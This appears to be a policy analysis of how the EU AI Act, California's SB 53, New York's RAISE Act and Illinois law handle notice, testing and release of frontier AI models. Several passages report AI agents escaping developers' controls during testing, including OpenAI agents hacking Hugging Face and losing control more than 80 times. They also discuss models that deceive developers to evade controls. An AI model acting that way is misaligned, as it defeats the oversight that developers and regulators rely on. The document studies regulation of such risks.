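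On 11 September Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission was also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had earlier offered the agency access to its Mythos model, so this testing seems to have relied on cooperation rather than Article 92.

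Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing the same report, says both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. "Investigating" is probably an overstatement, because on 9 November Virkkunen was still describing investigations as a possible next step, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

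The Commission had sent the two companies further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and said the companies sometimes seemed unaware of what their own agents were doing. Any system that depends on developers' reports has this weakness, with or without a waiting period.

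In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow up the Commission's information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where needed. They also asked for the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

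By early December 2026 the Commission appeared to have used only its power to request information. It had announced no evaluation under Article 92, no restriction or recall of a model, and no fine.

Any tougher action over the summer's incidents would face a legal objection. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think it therefore does not cover the incidents, which happened during tests. The Commission can reply that Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development. If the lawyers are right, the developer in the example might still have to notify the Commission in February, but the AI Office might be unable to compel access to the model until it is on the market.

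## Why the EU acts after market placement and what a change would take

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act ranked AI systems by their intended purpose, which left no obvious place for a model that can both write software and screen job applicants. According to the law firm CMS, the member states were still discussing the proposal on this basis in December 2022, and the success of generative AI then made the approach seem insufficient. Negotiators added rules for general-purpose models in 2023.

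### From Parliament's text to the December 2023 deal

In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre at Stanford University, borrowed many of these duties for a compromise it published that December. The borrowed duties required developers to disclose information such as the computing power used, the model's capabilities and limits, its foreseeable risks and its test results, but gave no authority a say before release. Stanford CRFM wanted binding rules but recommended registering models through a simple form "with no subsequent approvals", to keep costs low.

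Spain, which then chaired the Council of member states, came closer to an outside check. Euractiv reported that it circulated possible compromises on 17 October. *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), an industry statement from the European AI Forum, describes three tiers. All foundation models would have had transparency duties, "very capable" ones above a compute threshold would have had additional duties, and general-purpose systems with very many users would have had a third set of rules. Officially vetted outside testers would have attacked the very capable models to find flaws.

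The Forum objected that this testing process was unclear and that the extra duties would delay companies' entry to the market. Its own counter-proposal, which the German developer Aleph Alpha co-signed, would still have required developers of closed models to put them through external red-teaming before market entry, using testers vetted by the AI Office, and to send the office the results. Developers who published their models and documentation would have been exempt. The proposal mentions no power to object, so a company could apparently have filed alarming results and released the model the next day.

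After a negotiating session on 24 October, agreement on a tiered approach seemed close, and Parliament gave up its plan to cover all foundation models alike, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). In early November Spain proposed a supervision scheme. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) explains that the Commission could have investigated on its own initiative or after a complaint, demanded access to a model, and ordered the developer to comply. For "high-impact" models it would have had to use red teams, either internal or external. Akin's account does not tie the investigation to a release date. The plan is much closer to the Commission's present powers to question, test and restrict models than to a licence.

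France, Germany and Italy then opposed even this. Their joint paper called for codes of conduct with no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The rules would have bound only companies that signed up, as The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains. TechInformed quotes the paper's main argument, that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". Developers would have had to write model cards, short documents describing a model, but no outsider would have checked a model before release.

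The three governments' opposition blocked the talks. A meeting on 27 November made no progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. By then the Commission had circulated a compromise that kept the tiers and added codes of practice for models with systemic risk. On 9 December the negotiators reached a provisional deal that included binding obligations for foundation models, according to SwissCore's *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act*.

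The final Act has tiers and binding duties, as Parliament and Spain wanted, and leaves much of the detail to a code. It does not require testing by vetted outsiders before release. Spain and Parliament most likely gave up that requirement because they needed the three governments' consent to keep any binding duties. This is an inference from the order of events, since none of these accounts describes such a trade.

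They also do not mention a waiting period. The negotiators argued over whether developers should have legal duties and who should test their models, but there is no sign that anyone proposed a waiting period.

### The check that high-risk systems must pass

The same Act does require a check before release for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring or as safety components in products. Under Article 43, the provider must show that the system meets the legal requirements, through a procedure called a conformity assessment, before placing it on the market.

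For many of these systems, the provider does the assessment itself. Others need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to check products. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are currently the only stand-alone uses on the Act's high-risk list that involve notified bodies, according to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the Act in July 2026. Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a public agency, the market surveillance authority, acts as the notified body for systems that law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions will use.

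The Omnibus also gave the Commission a role in testing before release. A new Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for conformity assessments of certain systems, although the Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies and the provider pays. A system has to meet three conditions:

- the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it, or the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine;
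- the Act classifies the system as high-risk;
- Article 43 requires a third party to assess it.

The first condition excludes systems related to products under EU product safety law, such as medical devices, unless they are part of a large platform. That leaves mainly biometric systems. For example, if OpenAI built a facial recognition service on its own model, the service might need an assessment through the AI Office before launch, in which case OpenAI could not launch it without an answer. Neither the underlying model nor a chatbot built on it would need this assessment, as long as the chatbot was not high-risk.

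The role will not matter in practice for some time, because the Omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. It left the obligations for general-purpose models unchanged, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules*.

### Five explanations for the difference

The best-documented reason models face no comparable check is the lack of agreed standards. France, Germany and Italy rejected "untested norms", according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), and the European AI Forum complained that nobody had defined the proposed requirements. Even Stanford CRFM, which favoured outside audits, wanted the AI Office to decide which risk evaluations were acceptable and how to certify auditors.

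In 2026, five years after the Commission proposed the Act, the EU delayed its high-risk rules partly because the standards for them were late. High-risk systems at least have a defined use, so an assessor of general-purpose models in 2023 would have had even less to work with. But lawmakers postponed the high-risk check rather than abolishing it, and a waiting period does not need a full set of standards. The AI Office could use 30 days to read a report and warn others without certifying anything, though it would need some legal test if it could also object.

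A second explanation is that a general-purpose model has no fixed use to assess. The European Commission points out that the Act's requirements for systems depend on the context of use, which explains why lawmakers could not simply extend Article 43 to these models. It does not explain why there is no outside check at all. The Mozilla Foundation argued that some risks arise during a model's development, and that small companies building on the model may be unable to fix them. The final Act partly reflects this argument by requiring developers to assess systemic risks whatever the model's eventual use.

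Many observers attributed this to concern for European developers. The French developer Mistral complained loudly about the compliance burden, and members of the trade association DigitalEurope opposed the two-tier approach, according to Stanford CRFM. However, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller firms, wanted duties on foundation models. Companies lobbied, and the French and German governments took a similar position, but the evidence doesn't show that the lobbying caused it. Taylor Wessing notes that Spain's tiers would in any case have mainly affected leading developers from outside Europe.

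The speed of change in AI is a weaker explanation for why the EU acts after market placement. The Forum warned that lawmakers would constantly have to update any fixed compute figure. Stanford CRFM agreed that the field was uncertain and suggested letting the AI Office change the thresholds quickly. The Act lets the Commission change them. Rapid change is a reason to make thresholds adjustable, but it isn't an argument against examining a model before release.

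The Act's origins probably matter as much as any of these arguments. Stanford CRFM describes the Act's purpose and legal basis as product safety regulation, which generally makes manufacturers responsible for ensuring that a product complies before they sell it, while public authorities police the market afterwards. Requiring a regulator to examine every frontier model before release would have departed from this pattern, and lawmakers had little reason to attempt that while they were deadlocked over whether to regulate models at all.

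### Amending the Act

The secure way to introduce a waiting period is to amend EU law under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to improve how its single market works. The Commission makes a proposal, and Parliament and the Council must agree on the same text. A uniform wait would suit this legal basis because it would prevent developers from facing a different delay in each country. The Omnibus is a useful precedent because it also relied on Article 114 and banned the sale of some AI systems, including those that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

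The Digital Omnibus also shows how quickly an amendment can pass. The Commission published its draft on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026). Negotiators failed to agree at their second session on 28 April 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026) but reached a compromise in May. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), 250 days after the draft. The original Act took more than three years, but the Omnibus negotiators had a strong reason to hurry because the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied from 2 August.

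Parliament or the Council could add a waiting period to a later proposal to amend the Act, even if the Commission's draft did not include one. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Council introduced the ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual images in March 2026, although it was absent from the Commission's draft. But the political mood in spring 2026 favoured lighter rules. GDN Online described the May agreement as "watered-down" and reported critics' view that Europe was giving in to large technology companies. The incidents of that summer may have changed some minds.

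Inserting "30 days" into Article 52 would not be enough, because the existing notice can arrive before there is a model to test. The waiting period would need to start from a second notice with test results for the finished model. Lawmakers would also have to decide what the AI Office could object to, what happens if it stays silent, and what fine applies to an early release.

Lawmakers would also need to address the AI Act's scope. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the Act as covering companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models". The Act generally excludes testing and development before that point. An amendment could simply forbid developers to place a model on the market until the waiting period ended. If lawmakers also wanted the AI Office to test the model during that period, they should say so expressly, or developers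 could argue that the exclusion still applied.

### What the Commission could do without an amendment

The Commission cannot create a waiting period by delegated act. It may use delegated acts only for subjects listed in Article 97 of the Act, and only to change non-essential parts of the law. For systemic-risk models, the list includes the compute threshold in Article 51 and the criteria for designating models under Article 52. It does not include the duty to notify, the duties in Article 55 or the powers in Article 93. The Commission could raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, for example, unless Parliament or the Council objected within three months (or six, if either extended the period). That would change which developers have to notify without changing what happens after notification.

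The Code of Practice leaves more room for advance notice. A revised version could require signatories to send the AI Office their Model Report at least 30 days before market placement. The European Commission has said that the Code may include commitments to involve the AI Office and third parties throughout a model's life, as far as developers need this to comply with the Act. It has also said that the Code should not cover how the AI Office enforces the rules. A fixed lead time might fit within these limits, but a power for the AI Office to object to market placement could not.

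The report for the example model would be due by 1 August for a release on 1 September. If a European partner's access on 1 August counts as placing the model on the market, the report would be due around 1 July, the day training ends. The developer would have no time to test the finished model before reporting, so in practice it would have to delay the partner's access.

A developer could avoid the lead time by not signing the Code. The Commission could once have partly addressed this by approving a code through an implementing act (a measure that sets out how to apply a law), giving it general validity across the EU. The Omnibus removed that power. According to its preamble, codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the Act.

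The Commission also appears to keep the power to lay down common rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55 if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate. It could try to use these rules to set deadlines for developers to finish their risk assessments or report the results. A general ban on release would be much harder to defend as a way of carrying out the two articles, since neither contains one.

The remaining option is Article 93, under which the Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model. Suppose the AI Office learned in August that the example model was very good at attacking power grids. If the article applies before market placement, which is uncertain, the Commission could ask the developer not to release the model on 1 September until it had fixed the problem. The developer might instead offer to delay the launch or begin with a small group of users, and the Commission could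 make that offer binding. Either way, the full release would be delayed, but only for this model and for stated reasons.

The Commission could not safely use Article 93 to impose a standard 30-day wait on every developer. The article allows measures only where they are "necessary and appropriate", which suggests that the Commission must judge each case individually. A developer told to wait merely because its model was large could argue that the Commission was making a general rule that lawmakers had never adopted.

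The Omnibus also gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over an app through which a developer offers its own model. The Office can inspect premises, impose daily penalties and restrict the app's availability. However, it generally needs to suspect a breach of the Act before it can open an investigation, and relatively few of the Act's rules apply to a chatbot that is not high-risk. The powers also cover the AI system and not the underlying model, so they would not stop a developer from publishing the model's weights.

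### Proportionality and the freedom to conduct a business

Any of these measures would have to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business. Lawmakers can limit that freedom by law if they preserve its essence and keep the limit proportionate to a legitimate aim. The preamble to the Omnibus applies this test to the new bans on sexual images. It calls them "closely tailored", partly because the ban on non-consensual images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and partly because providers of systems not meant for such images need only take reasonable and adequate precautions.

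A waiting period would be less severe than a ban, since most models would reach the market no more than a month late. But it would be harder to defend as closely tailored, because it would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones. The EU would have a stronger case if it set the threshold above 10^25 FLOP, cleared models that raise no concern early, and exempted minor updates.

The case for necessity is strongest for models whose weights the developer intends to publish, because a recall would come too late. If a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer could argue that withdrawing it after release is a less restrictive alternative. The Commission would have to respond that serious harm could occur before it acted.

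The EU would also have to show that the delay achieves something. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but sets no staffing level. If the office usually let the 30 days pass without opening the file, a developer could reasonably question in court whether the wait served any purpose.

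## State transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois

In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, the first state law written specifically for frontier AI, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws. All three laws require developers to report on each new model but allow the report to appear on the day of release.

### What SB 53 requires

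SB 53 covers anyone who has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations or started a training run meant to exceed that figure. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the full statute, the count includes operations used for fine-tuning and other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal had left that point unclear. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

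The duties centre on catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

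| Document | Who must produce it | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | The public | Before or at the same time as release |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
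| Incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| Urgent incident report | All frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovering an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Only the last three are notification duties, because the first two documents go to the public. Most of the notices go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates California's disaster response.

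In the safety framework, a large developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the capability levels the developer treats as dangerous, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its own models internally. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, SB 53 sets no specific standards for any of this. Developers need only explain whether and how they manage the risks.

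Developers do, however, have to comply with the frameworks they write. If a developer promised in its framework to hold back any model that failed a certain safety test, releasing such a model would break the law. This is the closest SB 53 comes to restricting a release, but the developer writes the restriction and can remove it. On the statute's wording, a developer could drop the promise on 31 August, release the model on 1 September and publish the change, with its reasons, as late as 30 September.

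The transparency report can be short. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their framework. They may leave out trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security if they describe what they removed and why.

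A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, misses an incident deadline, makes a false statement about its risks or breaks its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor or federal officials. SB 53 gives the office no power to test a model or delay a release. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, as CalMatters (2025) noted, and even legislators may see redacted copies.

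### The example model in California

Suppose the developer in the example has more than $500 million in revenue. It becomes subject to SB 53 for this model by 1 March, when training begins, but SB 53 doesn't require it to tell anyone about the run. The developer would already have notified the EU by 15 February.

The company's staff start using the model on 1 July. Any assessment of the catastrophic risk from this use goes in the company's next summary to the Office of Emergency Services. If the company sends these summaries at the end of each calendar quarter, the first one to cover this use could arrive on 30 September, 29 days after the public release.

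Under SB 53, the developer has to publish the report by 1 August if the trusted partners are using the model in their own businesses, but not yet if they are testing it for the developer. The report is due by the time the model is deployed, which the law defines as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

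On 1 September the company can release the model and publish the report at the same time, without showing the report to any official beforehand. SB 53 accepts a system card, the technical description that developers commonly publish at launch, in place of a separate report if it contains the required information.

When the company trains the model further in November, it must issue a new report only if it has "substantially modified" the model. The company must explain in its own framework how it decides that. If a waiting period were attached to this report, whether it restarted would therefore be partly up to the company, unless lawmakers also defined a substantial modification.

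### New York's bar on unsafe release

The New York legislature went further than California's by passing the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill's text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model acting criminally with no meaningful human intervention.

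The bill counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. The prohibition might therefore have applied to the example model from 1 July, when staff start using it, two months before the public release.

The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, or asked a court for an injunction, which could in principle have stopped a dangerous release. But the bill gave the state no set period to object before a release, and the attorney general would often have had little evidence to show a judge in time. Developers had to send the state a redacted copy of their safety protocol before deployment, with no minimum interval. They had to record and keep their test results, but not file them. The state would probably have learned of a problem only after the launch, unless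 an employee came forward or the attorney general asked to see the fuller protocol and found something alarming in it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, days after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation, according to the law firm Jones Walker. She had already agreed changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". Her complaint fits the ban on release fairly well, because the bill did not specify how much risk was unreasonable. A regulator with an objection window would also have to decide how much risk was unreasonable, but it could do so model by model and explain its reasons.

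The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the bar with duties modelled on California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical. A developer can therefore publish its New York report on launch day, as it can in California.

New York kept a faster deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days, according to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Suppose the example model escapes its developer's controls on 10 August, and the escape meets both states' definitions of a critical safety incident without posing an immediate danger to life. The developer would have to report it to New York by 13 August and to California by 25 August. Both deadlines fall before the planned release, but neither state's law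 would let officials postpone the release.

The reports will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The original bill would have sent them to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Large developers also have to register, and WXXI News reported in October 2026 that registration would begin that November, ahead of the law's main start date of 1 January 2027. The office will learn from registration which companies to watch, but not when they plan to release models.

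Unlike California's Office of Emergency Services, the New York office has a general power to make rules, which IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes as a power to adopt the rules needed to implement the Act. The office could probably use it to specify what a report must contain. It would struggle to justify a 30-day wait before release as a way of implementing the Act, because the Act allows a developer to publish its report and release its model at the same time.

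### Annual audits in Illinois

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois adds annual audits from 2028, when its reports on new models also begin.

An annual audit may not coincide with a model's release. If the example developer released its model on 1 September 2028 and was audited in December, the auditor could find that the company had broken its own framework, but the public would already have had the model for three months. The audit could still influence the next release, since a developer that expects an outsider to check its records has more reason to follow its framework.

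How much an audit adds depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. Rif Saurous of the evaluation nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports his remarks and a state panel's possible remedy, which is to have officials assign auditors to companies.

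### Why California settled for transparency

The bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, SB 1047, would have regulated developers before they had a model to release. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it that February. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists its most controversial provisions:

- developers would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down before they began training it;
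- independent assessors would have audited developers every year;
- developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident;
- penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

For a model with $200 million of training compute, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $20 million, twenty times the cap in SB 53. The state would have had stronger grounds to punish a careless developer, but the list contains no waiting period or objection window in which the state could have examined a model.

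Newsom called SB 1047 "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. According to Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms’*, he mainly objected that the bill covered all large models regardless of risk, rather than high-risk models of every size. He also asked for regulation based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

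Newsom's objection to selecting models by size cannot fully explain his veto of SB 1047, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also selects models by training compute. The bills differed much more in the burden they placed on developers than in how they selected models. A compute threshold may be much more tolerable when it triggers a duty to publish a report than when it triggers an audit or a shutdown requirement. A waiting period triggered by compute would raise Newsom's objection again, since it would delay large models that turned out to be harmless.

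Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto instead to the technology industry's objections. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) recalls that several of the largest developers fought the bill fiercely, though it also divided Silicon Valley. The lobbying continued over SB 53, and Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that it weakened that bill. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

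After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to suggest a better policy. One of its three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and summed up its approach as "trust but verify".

According to TIME, the report warned of "potentially irreversible harms" and cited evidence that AI was close to letting novices create biological threats. OpenAI's o3 model had reportedly outperformed 94% of virologists on one evaluation. If some harms cannot be undone, that is an obvious reason to check models before release.

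As a first step, the experts' report recommended more disclosure and evaluations by outsiders who could check the companies' claims. The experts wanted rules in proportion to the risk that would not stifle innovation, but they thought governments lacked the information to write them. Developers did not always disclose how they tested models before deployment or what happened afterwards. Jackson notes that access can be a problem for outside evaluators, as METR received only "limited access" for an evaluation in 2024.

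SB 53 adopted the first half of this advice more fully than the second. Large developers must report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The paper also quotes Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

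Federal politics gave states another reason for caution. While the experts were writing, Republicans in Congress proposed to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Trump's order of 11 December 2025 then discouraged state rules and favoured a uniform national policy. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides (preempts) it. The threat of federal preemption probably encouraged New York to copy California, because matching laws are easier to defend than differing ones, though Hochul's quoted memorandum gives a different reason.

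Some of the industry's opposition has since softened. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 by having developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. (Engadget adds that OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024, but Wiener introduced that bill in January 2025, so the article probably means SB 1047.) OpenAI's request did not address how long developers should wait before releasing a model.

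### A ballot measure with an objection window

One Californian proposal did contain an objection window. Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), a ballot measure submitted to the attorney general in January 2026, would have created a commission to review each "capability expansion" by a frontier AI company. The measure has not become law, but it shows in detail how a state might write such a rule.

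The length of the wait would have depended on whether the commission had certified the company as meeting the best practices already in use elsewhere in the industry. A certified company would have had to give 14 days' notice of an expansion, and only an emergency order could have stopped the expansion. Any other company would have had to give 45 days' notice, with a description of the expansion, its own assessment of the harms and its plans to reduce them. It could have gone ahead if the commission did not object in that time.

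Until the commission wrote its own criteria, both training and deploying a system with more than 10^26 operations would have counted as an expansion. An uncertified developer in the example would therefore have needed to file by 15 January to begin training on 1 March, and again by 18 July to release the model publicly on 1 September. The model would have been finished for more than two weeks by 18 July, so the developer could have included at least some test results in the second filing.

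The commission's power to object was narrow. It could have delayed an uncertified company for up to 180 days, but only after finding that the company's protections were materially inadequate, that a certified competitor had shown better ones to be feasible, that the gap created a material risk of harm, and that the delay was necessary to keep the company from overtaking that competitor. The company could have ended the delay early by fixing the problem.

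This comparative test addresses the complaint that nobody knows what level of risk is acceptable, because the commission would only have needed to compare companies with one another. However, the measure would have worked better at stopping one company that lagged behind the others than at stopping a whole industry that was moving too fast. If every company had equally poor protections against some danger, the commission could have delayed them for it only through an emergency order, which required substantial evidence of a clear and present danger.

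Under the draft, a company would have received approval automatically if the commission missed a deadline, and it could have gone to court over excessive demands for information. These provisions were meant to keep the commission from turning its window into an approval regime. However, the draft would also have let the commission require prior approval for a high-risk category of expansions. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that the new commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees and penalties on the companies would generally have covered.

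### SB 53 in its first year

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a report on how to implement SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend the law as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which rules written too early may entrench bad policy but waiting for proof may leave society exposed. On this view, SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for later, possibly stricter laws. They also acknowledge that many governments will want assurance that a model has passed appropriate safety tests before they allow its deployment, and SB 53 does not provide that assurance.

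The report is more a guide to carrying out the law than an audit of its results. It discusses which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident information, among other choices. These questions were still open more than ten months after SB 53 took effect, which suggests that implementation was at an early stage. Several contributors have since taken jobs at organizations with a stake in the answers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 expert group, is now at Anthropic, and another member of the writing group works at the Office of Emergency Services.

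California's SB 53 lets the state read what companies send it and sue over false statements, but nothing in the statute lets officials examine a model to find out whether a statement is false. Ziosi and colleagues say that the "trust but verify" approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation finds no systematic means of doing so, and the text of SB 53 supports that criticism.

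The summer's incidents exposed another gap in SB 53, which recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported deaths and happened during a cyber evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that it fell outside all four. CalMatters reports that advocates of stricter rules want to lower this threshold.

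California's first major court case over a frontier developer's safety practices relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" given the company's flawed test environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). Bonta says in the complaint that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

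Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named OpenAI companies, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The injunctions he seeks could matter far more, because a judge might order changes to how the company develops and tests its models. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known, and the Office of Emergency Services need not start its annual incident summaries until January 2027.

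Newsom had meanwhile returned to some ideas he vetoed in 2024. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules, and they reported in mid-November. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes proposals for state safety standards, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and limits on using AI to design its own successors. The proposals would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

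Its most drastic proposal is an emergency shutdown power. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court afterwards. Unlike a waiting period, the power would apply only to models for which officials had such evidence.

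The panel's recommendations have no legal force. From 7 December 2026, legislators could introduce bills based on them, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown authority. A bill requiring developers to finish independent testing before launch could delay releases. The published accounts describe testing at every stage but no requirement that developers wait for the results.

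## Voluntary testing before release

California officials can read what developers report about their models but cannot test the models. Federal testers can evaluate models with the developers' permission, and they had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. This testing gives the government far better evidence than a notice does, but no legal power to delay a release. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary review of up to 30 days. Before they had finished designing it, OpenAI limited the launch of a new model at the government's request.

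### The agreements with CAISI

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agreements give the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The agreements are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so a company that withheld a model from the institute would not have broken the law.

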